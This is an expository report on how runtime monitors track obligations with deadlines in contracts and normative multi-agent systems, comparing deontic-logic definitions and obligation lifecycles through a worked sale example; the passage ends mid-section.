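# Runtime monitoring of obligations with deadlines in multi-agent systems and contract languages

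## Obligations, contract state and the problem of the missing action

In runtime monitoring of obligations, a program called a monitor reads a stream of events and a clock while a system operates. It reports whether each obligation in force has been fulfilled, has been violated or is still undecided because the party has time left to perform. Researchers have built monitors for commercial contracts, web services and groups of software agents. Many of these monitors draw on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

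Much of the difficulty lies in obligations with a deadline, which require a party to bring about a condition no later than a stated time or event. A party can breach such an obligation by doing nothing, and then the log contains no action that a monitor could identify as the breach.

A simple sale shows the problem. A supplier must deliver goods within 10 days of an order. The buyer may reject the goods within 7 days of delivery, and otherwise they count as accepted. The buyer must pay within 30 days of acceptance. Suppose the buyer orders on day 0, the supplier delivers on day 8, and the buyer has not rejected the goods by day 15. The goods then count as accepted on day 15, and payment is due by day 45.

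### Parties who can break the rules

The buyer and the supplier may be people, companies or programs. Computer scientists call a group of interacting autonomous programs a multi-agent system. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines such a system as normative if its agents can decide whether to follow explicit rules and further rules specify how far the agents may change the explicit rules. Norms in a normative system are soft constraints, which a party can violate, so somebody has to monitor the parties and respond to violations.

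Each duty in the sale contract is an obligation type, a general clause that can apply many times. The order of day 0 creates one obligation instance, "deliver this order by day 10". If the buyer orders again on day 3, that creates a second instance with a deadline of day 13, and a monitor then needs a way to match a delivery on day 8 to one of the two. Farrell, Sergot and colleagues (2005), in *Using the Event Calculus for Tracking the Normative State of Contracts*, address this in an agreement for a mail service that bills its customer monthly. Each billing event creates a new instance of the duty to pay, with the amount attached, and the entry that later records a payment includes the number of the instance it settles.

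An instance is active while it is in force and has been neither fulfilled nor violated. It becomes fulfilled if the required condition comes about in time, and violated if the deadline comes first. An instance can also end without being fulfilled or violated. For example, the buyer and the supplier might cancel the sale on day 4, and the duty to deliver has then expired (writers on the subject use "expired" in several senses). A violation can also bring a further duty into force, called a reparation, such as a duty to pay damages for a failed delivery. The reparation may well have its own deadline.

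### Facts, powers and contract state

A monitor's log mostly records brute facts, such as a van stopping at the buyer's warehouse or a bank moving £500 from one account to another. The contract's clauses concern deliveries, acceptances and payments, which are institutional facts and exist only under some set of rules. Roversi, writing on rules that make new kinds of activity possible, cites John Searle's formula for the link between the two kinds of fact, "X counts as Y in context C". He doubts that every such rule must have this structure, but it suits contracts well. Farrell and colleagues illustrate it with possession and ownership. Physically holding a thing is a brute fact, and whether the holder owns it depends on whether possession counts as ownership under the relevant rules. In the sale, a transfer of money counts as payment only if the right amount reaches the right party. Without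 that rule, a monitor could record every transfer but could not give a verdict on the duty to pay.

Some acts change what the parties owe each other, and a power is the ability, given by rules, to make such a change. For example, the buyer has a power to reject the goods, and using it on day 12 means that the duty to pay never arises. Farrell and colleagues distinguish power from permission to use it and from the practical ability to use it. Their example, which goes back to the logician David Makinson, is a priest whose church does not permit him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in its faith. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, he may be reprimanded, but the couple are still married because he had the power to marry them. On day 16 the buyer still has the practical ability to send an email that reads "we reject these goods",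 but no longer has the power to reject them.

Farrell and colleagues define the normative state of a contract at a given time as all the instances of normative relations that hold between the parties at that time, plus the current values of the contract's variables. They use "normative relation" to cover obligations, permissions, powers and similar relations. The contract state changes as events arrive and time passes.

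In the mail service agreement, one variable adds up the daily charges of a customer whose mailbox has exceeded its quota. At the monthly billing event, that total and the fixed fee become a new obligation to pay, and the variable returns to zero. The new obligation is a change in contract state, but the customer's receipt of an invoice at that point is not in itself one.

Farrell and colleagues compute the inventory with the event calculus, a logical formalism for working out what holds at a given time from the events up to then. They add no theory of obligation, so "obligation" is only a label in their notation and nothing connects a duty to pay with a permission to pay. They also assume that somebody has already checked the contract for contradictions, such as one clause requiring an act that another forbids. This approach seems to be enough for bookkeeping, as they report that it sufficed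 for tens of service agreements. Those agreements all came from web services and similar businesses, so they are weak evidence about, say, construction contracts.

For the sale, the inventory develops as follows.

| Day | Event | Contract state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The buyer orders | The supplier must deliver by day 10 |
| 8 | The supplier delivers | The duty to deliver is fulfilled; the buyer has the power to reject until day 15 |
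| 15 | No act by either party | The power to reject is gone; the goods count as accepted; the buyer must pay by day 45 |
| 45 | The deadline for payment arrives | The duty to pay is fulfilled if the buyer has paid, and violated if not |

### Why watch at run time

Checking a system before it starts cannot always establish whether its agents will comply. In their survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) contrast run-time monitoring with design-time verification, in which an engineer checks whether the possible runs of a formally specified system comply with the norms. A lawyer drafting the sale contract could use such a check to make sure that the buyer never owes money for goods that never arrived, but not to establish that this supplier will deliver this order. That would require a specification of the supplier, which may not exist in an open system, where agents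 of unknown design take part. Even with a specification, the check can require too much computation.

Regimentation means designing the system so that nobody can break the rule. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, illustrate it with chess. A player at a wooden board can move a rook as if it were a bishop, and a referee has to notice, whereas an electronic game does not allow the move. The drawbacks of regimentation can outweigh its benefits, however. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the deliverer waits while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are in order. Nobody would receive a damaged parcel, but the post would be slow and inconvenient. The buyer's seven days in the sale contract remove that wait but allow defective deliveries to happen.

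Another reason duties to act are hard to regiment is that software can block a forbidden action, but blocking does not help when the violation is a failure to act. This may be why Grossi and colleagues say that tax payment is impossible to regiment, though they do not give a reason. A designer can sometimes have the system perform the act itself, for instance by taking the price out of a deposit the buyer made earlier. But someone still has to make the deposit, and there is no equivalent way to get goods out of a reluctant supplier's warehouse.

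So where parties keep their autonomy, the system has to rely on monitoring. Yet Dastani and colleagues found in 2018 that most architectures for normative multi-agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract component and rarely implemented one. Farrell and colleagues' tracker, a working Java program, is among the exceptions.

### The missing action

Farrell and colleagues quote a passage in which Jeremy Bentham distinguishes the offence of doing what a law prohibits from the offence of not doing what it commands. The distinction matters for monitoring because a program can detect a breach of a prohibition by waiting for the forbidden act to appear in the log, but a breach of a command involves no act to log. A supplier that misses its deadline is in breach on day 10 for the same inaction that was permitted on day 9.

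The monitor must therefore infer the breach, which requires an active obligation, a clock that has reached the deadline, and no record of performance. The supplier does not breach the contract by failing to deliver to people who never placed an order, because no obligation is active. The monitor also needs the clock to distinguish an empty log on day 5 from an empty log on day 10. The missing record is evidence of non-delivery only to the extent that a delivery would have been recorded.

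It is easy to lose one of these ingredients when writing the rule down. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, translate norms into conditions that a program can test. For a prohibition the condition is that the act occurred. For a duty to act before a deadline D, it is that no matching act exists with a time T earlier than D. In simplified notation:

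¬∃T (act at T ∧ T < D) → violation

Read literally, the left-hand side is already true on day 1 of the sale, since nobody has delivered by then. The test gives the right answer only if the program runs it at D or later, and the formula does not include that condition.

In Farrell and colleagues' approach, the monitor can add a timer event to the record when a deadline arrives, and the contract's rules can attach consequences to it as they would to any other event. In one of their scenarios, a mail service provider owes a customer a $25 refund by the end of the business day, and the customer owes the provider $50 within a month. The refund is recorded ten minutes later as an ordinary event, but the customer never pays. At the end of the month, a timer event, rather than an action by either party, puts the customer in breach. The contract moves into a state labelled "Terminable", which gives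 the provider the power to end the service, and the provider does so.

The same agreement also requires the provider to restore the service as soon as possible after a failure. This duty has no deadline, so the tracker can show it as active but has no event that would mark it as violated, however long it remains active. The contract works around this by charging the provider a penalty for every set number of minutes of downtime.

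A missed deadline can still leave an event in the log. Daskalopulu's *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes* represents a contract as a diagram whose states are collections of obligations and other legal relations, and whose arrows stand for the performance or non-performance of an act. In her example, a seller promises to deliver a pizza within half an hour. The single arrow for non-performance covers several cases: no pizza comes, the wrong pizza comes, the right pizza comes late, or the wrong pizza comes late. Only in the first case is there no delivery to observe. When a delivery is late, the breach begins before the delivery is observed. If the pizza arrives after fifty minutes, the seller has already been in breach for twenty. Daskalopulu acknowledges that her arrows for non-performance are only labels, and she offers no formal account of what it is for an action not to happen.

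### Three silences in one contract

From day 9 onwards, the contract state will change twice even if the log of the sale records no act by anyone. The effect of a party's inaction depends on which obligations and powers are in force at the time.

If a supplier, unlike the one in the timeline, never delivers, the duty to deliver is still active when day 10 ends. With no delivery on record, the instance becomes violated and the supplier is in breach. The consequences depend on terms that the example leaves out. Daskalopulu, who worked mainly with long-term engineering contracts such as gas purchase agreements, reports that a breach more commonly gives the other party a power, perhaps to end the contract or to impose a new duty on the offender. Such a reparation comes into force only if the injured party asks for it, so a monitor may have to wait for another act.

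The buyer's silence between day 8 and day 15 breaks no rule, because the buyer had a power to reject the goods but no duty to use it. On day 15 that power lapses, the goods count as accepted, and a duty to pay begins. Sales law has a similar rule. Under *Section 2-606* of Massachusetts's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer can accept goods by failing to make an effective rejection, but only after having a reasonable opportunity to inspect them. According to the textbook chapter *19.2 Performance by Buyer*, the buyer must then pay at the contract rate and, with some exceptions, can no longer reject the goods. Someone has to judge what counts as a "reasonable opportunity" in each case before setting a timer, whereas the example avoids that judgement by fixing the period at seven days.

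If no payment appears by day 45, the buyer is in breach. This resembles the supplier's failure, except that the duty to pay itself arose on day 15 without anyone acting. A monitor that missed the change on day 15 would have no active obligation on record on day 45 and would raise no alarm. That would be correct if the buyer had rejected the goods on day 12, and the log from day 13 to day 45 would be just as empty.

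## What an obligation with a deadline means in logic

If the log is empty on day 45, the buyer is in breach only if a duty to pay was in force, a term this report has not yet defined exactly. Logicians define it by stating what a duty implies about the possible courses of events. Their definitions differ in ways that affect monitoring, such as whether a late payment still has any effect.

### Time as a tree

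Much of this work uses CTL (computation tree logic), which treats time as a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state, and a state can have several successors, so the possible futures form a tree. On day 30 of the sale, the tree might have one branch where the buyer pays on day 40, another where the buyer pays on day 45 and a third where the buyer never pays. A path is a complete route through the tree from the present state.

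CTL formulas combine a quantifier over paths with a condition on what happens along them:

- A means "on every path from here", and E means "on at least one path from here".
- Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and Gφ that it holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means that ψ holds at some step and that φ holds from now up to and including that step.

On day 30, "EF the buyer pays" is true and "AF the buyer pays" is false. (Another version of "until" lets φ end one step earlier, and the choice affects whether a payment at the deadline itself is in time.)

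An obligation needs monitoring only if someone can break it. "The buyer must pay by day 45" therefore should not be translated as "on every path, the buyer pays by day 45", because that formula is false whenever the buyer is able to default. According to Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, the important difference between norms and other constraints on a system is that breaking a norm does not produce an inconsistency. If an engineer writes a prohibition on A as G¬A ("A never happens") and A happens anyway, the description of the case contradicts itself. The condition of a clause that begins "if A is forbidden and A happens" can then never be true, so the clause's remedy can never come into force.

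### Defining a duty by its violation

The usual solution is to add a proposition Viol(a) for each agent a, which is true at the steps where a is in violation. Paths on which the buyer defaults are then possible, and the duty means that those paths contain a violation. The idea of reducing obligation to something like violation goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson in the 1950s.

In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues apply it to deadlines. They write O(ρ ≤ δ) for an agent's obligation to achieve the condition ρ before the condition δ holds. The deadline δ is a proposition, so it can stand for a date or for an event such as dinner. If we ignore for now who brings ρ about, the truth condition is as follows.

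O(ρ ≤ δ) is true in a state if, on every path from that state, Viol(a) holds at every step j where δ holds and ρ has not held at any step up to j.

The same condition can be written in CTL:

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol(a)))

The innermost part, δ ∧ ¬Viol(a), describes a moment at which the deadline has arrived and the agent is not in violation. The part that starts with ¬ρ U describes a path that reaches such a moment without ρ coming about on the way. The ¬E in front means that no such path exists. So in every possible future, if the deadline arrives and the agent has not done what was required, the agent is in violation.

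For the sale, let ρ be "the buyer pays", δ be "it is the end of day 45" and a be the buyer. From day 15 onwards, the buyer pays in some futures and not in others. The formula excludes only those in which the buyer has not paid by the end of day 45 and is not in violation at that point. Its clause "if δ holds at j" is the condition missing from Aldewereld and colleagues' test for a missed deadline. On day 16 the buyer has not paid, but δ is false, so the formula does not require a violation.

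### What follows from such a duty

Under this definition, a duty to achieve ρ by a deadline implies a duty to achieve anything that follows from ρ by the same deadline. For example, if the buyer must pay by bank transfer by day 45, then the buyer must pay by day 45, because a path with no payment contains no bank transfer. This matches ordinary reasoning about duties, but the same rule also turns a duty to pay into a duty to "pay or burn down the supplier's warehouse", which is an old problem for logics of obligation. It does little harm here, because the duty to pay is still in force and burning down the warehouse does not fulfil it. But a program that listed every derivable duty for its users would include strange ones like this.

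A duty also carries over to any stronger deadline condition, meaning one that implies the original. If the buyer must pay before a month ends, the formula is also true with "a month ends on a Sunday" as the deadline, because that condition implies that a month ends. A later date is not a stronger condition, because "it is day 60" does not imply "it is day 45". So a duty to pay by day 45 does not yield a duty to pay by day 60. There may be a path on which the buyer still has not paid by day 60 and is in violation on day 45 but not on day 60.

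Two duties with the same deadline do not combine into a duty to make both conditions true at once if the conditions are events, which are true at one step and false afterwards. Suppose the buyer must pay by day 45 and must also return the empty crates by day 45. A buyer who pays on day 20 and returns the crates on day 40 has met both duties, although the two events never happened at the same time. The definition correctly blocks the inference to a combined duty. If ρ is instead "the buyer has paid", which stays true, and the crate condition is similar, then both hold on day 40 and the combined duty does follow. Anyone who encodes a clause therefore has to decide whether its condition is an event or a lasting state.

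An unfulfilled duty also persists. If O(ρ ≤ δ) is true today and ρ is false today, then O(ρ ≤ δ) is true tomorrow, because any offending path that began tomorrow would be part of one that begins today. Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, study this as the propagation property. They start from a standard combination of temporal and deontic logic and look for changes to its semantics that would secure the property without losing too much else.

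So the duty persists until ρ comes about, even after the deadline δ has passed, because the argument does not depend on δ. Dignum and colleagues observe this of their operator. The effect depends on whether the deadline can recur. If δ is "a month ends", a buyer who misses one month-end and still has not paid at the next is in violation again. If δ is "it is the end of day 45", that moment never returns, so the formula is still true on day 46 but no longer excludes any path.

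### How paying creates a duty to pay

The definition's main flaw also comes from a formula that is true because it excludes nothing. Dignum and colleagues found that, under the definition, an agent that is going to achieve ρ before δ is obliged to achieve it. Suppose the buyer has arranged a £10 donation to charity that will go out on day 20 whatever else happens. Every path that reaches day 45 includes the donation, so there is no path on which the buyer reaches day 45 with neither a donation nor a violation. By the definition, the buyer is therefore obliged to donate by day 45.

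The problem is that the definition only excludes one kind of path, so the formula is true whenever no such path exists, whatever the reason. A duty is one possible reason, but the formula is also true if performance is certain, if the deadline will never come, or if the agent is already in violation. Viol(a) does not record which duty a has broken, so a buyer who is certain to be in breach of a lease on day 45 would also have an "obligation" to climb Everest by day 45.

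Governatori describes a related difficulty with permissions. In his invented privacy act, nobody may collect personal information without a court order, and nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information. He tries translating "A is permitted" into temporal logic as FA, "A happens at some time". An organisation that collects personal information illegally makes that formula true, so it seems to have permission to collect personal information, and with it medical information, although the act permits neither. As with the donation, the formula describes what happens rather than what is required or allowed.

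Dignum and colleagues suggest that their first definition captures only half of a causal link. It guarantees a violation if the agent fails to perform, but does not rule one out if the agent performs. To fix this, they add a success condition, which states what must be true on the paths where the agent performs in time. Writing that condition involves some choices about what a deadline is.

### Choices that ordinary language leaves open

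One choice is whether the duty continues after the deadline. An author who misses a conference deadline gains nothing by sending the paper a week later, but a driver who has to pay a traffic fine by the end of the month still owes the money after that. Monthly mortgage payments are a third case, because the same duty recurs each month.

Another is what happens if the deadline never comes. Someone may have to finish a job before dinner, and then the dinner is cancelled. Dignum and colleagues set out three possible positions:

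- There can be no obligation with a deadline that never arrives.
- There is such an obligation, but it is void because nobody can ever violate it. This is how the violation-only definition works.
- The agent must still comply at some point, however late.

The last of these seems closest to what parties to a contract usually intend. If a company must pay an invoice "before the next audit" and then abolishes its audits, the supplier will still expect its money. But if the duty is only to comply eventually, a monitor can never report a violation.

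More recent systems still have to deal with duties that have no definite deadline. In one example from *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), a doctor must share a treatment with a patient after the patient's lab results are ready, and the rule uses the infinity symbol for the missing deadline. The doctor's duty resembles the mail provider's duty to restore service as soon as possible. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) translate an undated promise as "at some future moment, the agent ought to do it at that moment", so the duty falls at a definite future moment that the formula doesn't identify. Broersen, who co-wrote *Meeting the Deadline*, argues elsewhere that obligations to achieve something generally need a deadline.

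If the deadline condition is already true when the duty begins, Dignum and colleagues prefer to say that violation is unavoidable, even if ρ is also true at that moment, because an agent needs time to decide and act. In their definitions, a duty that is impossible to perform also leads to violation. If the supplier's only stock burns on day 3, a violation on day 10 is certain, although one could instead say that the duty to deliver has ceased to exist. They add that in a model with continuous time, one could declare the violation as soon as performance becomes impossible. However, Dignum and Kuiper (1999), in *Specifying deadlines with continuous time using deontic and temporal logic*, found that definitions made for separate time steps could not simply be reused in continuous time.

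An obligation can also specify who has to do the work. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a person fails to write the introduction to a paper as required, and a co-author tired of waiting writes it instead. It is not obvious that the first person has fulfilled the obligation. To make a duty personal, Dignum and colleagues replace ρ with Eₐρ, read as "a sees to it that ρ", using an operator from the family of logics known as stit (short for "sees to it that"). In their version an act takes one step, so if Eₐρ is true now, ρ is true at the next step.

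The personal reading does not suit every clause. If the buyer's parent company transfers the money on day 40, the supplier has been paid in full, yet under Eₐρ the buyer has not performed. Under plain ρ the transfer fulfils the duty, but so would a bank error that credited the right sum. A contract might need a condition between the two, such as a rule that a transfer by an authorised third party counts as payment by the buyer.

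### The "if and only if" definition

The repaired definition is stricter about what must happen on each path. O(ρ ≤ δ) is now true in a state if every path from that state meets these conditions:

- The deadline δ arrives at some step, and the agent is not in violation at any step before its first arrival.
- Either the agent sees to it that ρ before that step and is never in violation afterwards, or the agent does not, and is in violation from that step onwards for ever.

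The two definitions treat the buyer's possible futures as follows.

| What happens by day 45 | Violation-only definition | "If and only if" definition |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays and is not in violation | Allowed | Allowed, if no violation follows later |
| The buyer pays and is in violation | Allowed | Excluded |
| The buyer does not pay and is in violation | Allowed | Allowed, if the violation is permanent |
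| The buyer does not pay and is not in violation | Excluded | Excluded |

This settles several open choices. The duty ends when the deadline arrives, the agent must perform it itself, and violations persist. It also means that an obligation exists only if the deadline is certain to come. This condition is harmless for calendar dates but restrictive for events. If dinner never happens on even one path, nobody is obliged to finish the job before dinner.

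With the repair, being certain to do something no longer always implies an obligation to do it. If the donor might, on some path, be in violation of something after the donation goes out, the conditions fail and there is no obligation to donate. But a donor who is certain to give and will never be in violation of anything still meets every condition, and so still counts as obliged to give.

A more serious problem is that the definition uses one marker, Viol(a), for all of the agent's obligations. Suppose the buyer has a duty to pay by day 45 and a separate duty to return crates by day 60, and is able to miss the payment. On a path where the payment is missed, the buyer is in violation from day 45. But the duty to return the crates requires that the buyer not be in violation before day 60 on any path. The two duties therefore cannot both be true under this definition.

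Dignum and colleagues recognise that a violation should belong to a particular obligation, incurred at a particular time. They note that the duty to pay rent by the end of the month is a different obligation each month, and that a unique identifier for each would keep them apart, which is close to the idea of an obligation instance. However, identifiers hide logical relations. An obligation to pay a conference fee conflicts with a later ban on paying for conferences, but one could not detect this conflict from two violation markers with unrelated identifiers. Dignum and colleagues suggest giving each violation the same parameters as its obligation (the agent, the condition and the deadline) and leave the details for later work.

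Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, address the problem for computer simulations of societies. They criticise an earlier definition because it allowed no violation once the agent had performed the duty, so it could not represent repeated duties such as rent. In their logic, each violation is labelled with the norm, the agent, the time from which the norm applied and the time of the breach. They decide whether an agent has missed a repeated duty by counting deadlines, performances and earlier violations. If two rent deadlines have passed and the tenant has paid once, with no earlier violation, the tenant is in violation at the second deadline. A tenant who paid twice before the first deadline is not in violation, even though no payment came between the two deadlines.

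In their solution, a norm can produce only one current obligation at a time, so a tenant has no duty to pay June's rent until May's is paid or May's deadline has passed. In the sale, the supplier with orders due on days 10 and 13 would seem to have only the earlier duty on day 5, but a monitor for that contract has to show both.

Dignum and colleagues admit that the permanence of violations also fits poorly with the common practice of letting an offender make up for a breach, for example by paying a fine. In Mellema and Dignum's approach, it remains true on every later path that the violation occurred, and another operator records whether the agent has since repaired it. If a buyer pays damages on day 60, the violation is then repaired, but it is still true that the buyer missed the deadline.

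### Kinds of deadline

In the definitions so far, a deadline is always a limit on achieving something. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, start from examples instead, and object that earlier logics mostly did not address what happens after the deadline. They use rules with time intervals that are also defeasible, meaning that a stronger rule can override a weaker one, so an exception to a duty does not look like a violation.

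Their rules for paying an invoice within 30 days show how this works:

- When the customer receives the invoice, an obligation to pay begins, with no end date.
- If the customer pays while the obligation is in force, it ends at the next step.
- If the obligation is still in force 31 days after the invoice arrived, there is a violation.

With an invoice on day 0, payment on day 20 ends the obligation on day 21, so there is nothing left to violate on day 31. If the customer doesn't pay, missing the deadline causes a violation on day 31, but the customer still owes the money because no rule ends the obligation when the deadline passes.

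If a wedding cake must be delivered before the party, the obligation ends at the deadline, since the guests will have no use for a cake that arrives the next day.

Both duties are achievement obligations, which require the condition to hold at least once while the obligation is in force. A maintenance obligation requires it to hold the whole time. For example, a customer must keep a positive bank balance for 30 days after opening an account. If the balance becomes negative on day 20, the violation occurs that day, and the bank blocks the account from then on. The deadline on day 30 only releases the customer from the obligation.

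A monitor can confirm that the buyer fulfilled an achievement obligation as soon as it observes a single payment, but it can detect a violation only when the deadline passes. With a maintenance obligation, a single bad balance is enough to show a violation, and the monitor must wait until the deadline to confirm fulfilment.

The remaining distinction is whether the rules attach an explicit sanction. Dinner guests who arrive after dinner face no fine but miss the meal, which Governatori and colleagues call an implicit sanction. Their typology contains the following obligations:

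| Type of obligation | Explicit sanction | Survives the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Yes | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days or pay a fine as well |
| Achievement | Yes | No | Deliver a wedding cake before the party or lose the price |
| Achievement | No | Yes | Pay an invoice within 30 days, with no fine for lateness |
| Achievement | No | No | Arrive before dinner |
| Maintenance | Yes | No | Keep a positive balance for 30 days or have the account blocked |
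| Maintenance | No | No | Keep a positive balance for 30 days |

They apply the same distinctions to permissions, which gives 16 combinations, and they consider 9 of these to make sense. One is a customer's permission to return a product within 30 days of delivery. It resembles the buyer's right to reject the goods in the sale, although that right is a power as well as a permission. Some deadlines involve no norm. For example, a traveller who wants to reach Rome has to catch the 22:05 train only because it is the last one.

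The typology comes from invented examples, and real contracts may not use all of it. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) applied it to a contract for a marina berth in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*. They found achievement obligations, such as paying the rental fee within 10 weekdays of receiving the invoice, and maintenance obligations, such as the marina's duty to keep the berth free for the renter from 1 April to 1 November. They found no achievement obligation that ended at its deadline, as the duty to deliver the wedding cake does, though one contract cannot show how common that type is. In every achievement clause they found, late performance was still worth something.

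The hardest clause to formalize in the marina contract was the one that renews the contract unless one of the parties explicitly withdraws. Governatori and colleagues found several ways to write it in their logic, each with a different legal meaning. The payment clause raises a smaller problem, because their rule reports a violation at the eleventh time step after the invoice, which matches "10 weekdays" only if each time step is a weekday.

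### From all futures to one history

CTL definitions of obligation quantify over every path from the present state, but a monitor observes only the part of one path that has already happened. A log of the sale that ends on day 30 cannot establish that every future without payment contains a violation.

In the logic, the definition determines whether a duty exists, given a model in which the violations are already marked. A monitor instead takes the duty from the contract and has to mark any violation itself.

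To detect a violation, the monitor needs only the part of the truth condition that concerns a single path. If the deadline δ holds at step j and the required condition ρ has not held at any step up to j, the obligation is violated at j. A complete log contains everything needed for this test by step j. If the buyer pays on day 40, the monitor can report the duty as fulfilled that day. If day 45 ends without a payment, it can report a violation then. On day 30, with no payment yet, the instance is undecided, even if the buyer is insolvent and everyone expects a default.

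Some later logics are closer to this situation. Mellema and Dignum model time with a single past and a branching future, and they test for a violation by looking only at the past. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021) attaches time intervals to norms and defines satisfaction and violation over traces, each recording one run. Governatori and colleagues suggest that software based on their rules could check whether a specific scenario conforms to the norms, or warn users that a deadline is near or has passed. The marina, for instance, needs to remind customers who have not paid.

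A monitor cannot test other parts of the definitions in this way. No finite log can confirm that the buyer will never be in violation after paying, so the monitor should not make fulfilment depend on it. Keeping a violation permanent is easier, because the monitor can retain its entry. Day 45 will arrive, but dinner may never happen, in which case the duty to finish before dinner stays active until some other rule ends it.

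How a deadline is defined also affects what the monitor has to store. Suppose the buyer misses the day 45 deadline and pays on day 50. If the duty ended at the deadline, as with the wedding cake, the transfer discharges no duty, and the monitor needs another rule to classify it. If the duty survived, the transfer discharges it late. A monitor that stores a single status for each instance can then record only "violated" or "paid", although both are true.

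## The states an obligation passes through

A monitor needs rules about what to store for each instance of an obligation and when to change it. These rules usually form a lifecycle, which is a fixed set of states and the events that move an instance from one to another. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues observe in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using RDF 1.2 and SPARQL 1.2* that Ponder, Rei and several other languages for writing usage rules support time limits on obligations but have no model of obligation states, so they are of limited use for tracking.

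### Four states for one instance

*Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) describes a design by Modgil and colleagues that gave each norm only three states: inactive, active, and "either fulfilled or violated". A monitor for the sale has to distinguish fulfilment from violation, and it also needs a state for instances that end with neither.

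| State | What puts an instance into it | What takes the instance out | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The triggering event occurs | Performance, the deadline, or a rule that ends the duty early | No |
| Fulfilled | The required condition comes about in time | Nothing | Yes |
| Violated | The deadline arrives and the required condition has not come about | Nothing | Yes |
| Expired | Another rule, such as a cancellation clause, ends the duty while it is active | Nothing | Yes |

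In the sale, the instance "pay for this order by day 45" starts in the active state on day 15. It becomes fulfilled if the buyer pays on day 40, and violated if day 45 ends without payment. If the supplier agrees on day 20 to take the goods back and waive the price, the instance becomes expired. After a rejection on day 12, the instance never starts, so it cannot expire.

Each obligation instance goes through the state machine once. A late fee is a separate instance with its own deadline, and it starts in the active state when the original obligation is violated. This requires rules that can use the state of one obligation as a condition for another. Cranefield and colleagues found several earlier systems in which a program could detect violations but the rules could not refer to those violations.

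The machine can mishandle early payment. Suppose the buyer pays on day 10, while the buyer can still reject the goods. No instance is active, so the payment fulfils nothing. When the instance starts on day 15, a monitor that checks only for new payments will wait until day 45 and then report a violation. One remedy is to check past payments whenever an instance starts.

Another is to start the lifecycle sooner. Chopra and Singh, in *Custard*, present a language for norms whose status a program works out by querying databases and event logs. They describe the life of a commitment by five events:

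- **Created:** the debtor makes the commitment, which may depend on a triggering condition.
- **Detached:** the triggering condition occurs, so the debtor now has to perform.
- **Discharged:** the debtor performs.
- **Expired:** the triggering condition can no longer occur.
- **Violated:** the triggering condition has occurred, but the debtor can no longer perform in time.

In one of their examples, when a patient signs up, a company that stores health records commits to authorising any third party within a day of the patient granting that party access. Signing up creates the commitment and granting access detaches it. In the sale, the order on day 0 would create the buyer's commitment to pay, and acceptance on day 15 would detach it. A debtor can discharge a commitment before it is detached, so the payment on day 10 counts.

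Because these are events, not states, several can occur for the same instance. Chopra and Singh allow a commitment to be both expired and discharged, which happens when the debtor performs even though the trigger can no longer occur.

### Whether a violation can end

In the four-state machine, a violated instance stays violated, but *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*, by Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, allows a violation to end. Each norm has an activation condition that brings it into force, an expiration condition that ends it, and a separate condition that shows whether the party is complying. An obligation is violated whenever it is in force and the compliance condition is false. The violation ends if that condition becomes true again.

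They illustrate this with a repair company, Bob Repairs, which has seven days from the start of a contract to repair a car. The compliance condition is "seven days have not yet passed, or the car is repaired". The case develops as follows:

- The car is at the shop, so the obligation is in force. The seven days are still running, so the condition is true.
- The seven days pass without a repair. The condition becomes false and the obligation is violated, which brings a second obligation into force, to pay a fine.
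- Bob Repairs pays the fine, and the second obligation ends as fulfilled.
- Bob Repairs finally repairs the car. The condition of the first obligation is true again, and the repair also ends that obligation.

Oren and colleagues call an obligation unfulfilled if it is violated at the moment it ends, and fulfilled otherwise. The late repair therefore leaves the first obligation fulfilled, as a punctual one would have. The sequence of earlier states still shows the period of violation, but the final label does not.

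The expiration condition determines whether the obligation survives its deadline. If the obligation to repair the car also expired after seven days, it would end as unfulfilled, and Bob Repairs would owe only the fine.

The compliance condition needs equal care, because it must include any time allowed for performance. The condition for the fine is only that Bob Repairs has paid, so by the definitions Bob Repairs is in violation of that second obligation from the moment it arises until the payment. A buyer with 30 days to pay would likewise be in violation on day 16 if the drafter left the 30 days out of the condition.

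Temporary violations are useful because a penalty can depend on how long one lasts. If the buyer pays on day 50, the supplier can charge interest for five days, and the duty to pay remains in force until the buyer pays.

In Custard, by contrast, once an event has occurred, it has occurred for good, a property that Chopra and Singh call stability. They argue that it gives businesses confidence in the status of things. A violation on day 45 stays on record even after the payment on day 50. That payment also does not discharge the commitment, because it falls outside the period the commitment allows.

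A supplier needs to know that the buyer paid late when deciding whether to give credit again, and that the buyer has paid when deciding whether to send a debt collector. Neither final label records both facts. A simple solution is to store two fields for each instance. The first holds the verdict on the deadline, which never changes once it is "fulfilled" or "violated". The second records whether the debtor still owes anything. On day 46 the payment duty is then "violated, still owed", and on day 50 it becomes "violated, settled".

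### Letting the creditor decide

Lifecycles also differ in whether a missed deadline is automatically a violation. In the models so far, it is. In *Monitoring Cooperative Business Contracts in an Institutional Environment*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira let the creditor, the party owed the duty, partly decide whether a missed deadline becomes a violation.

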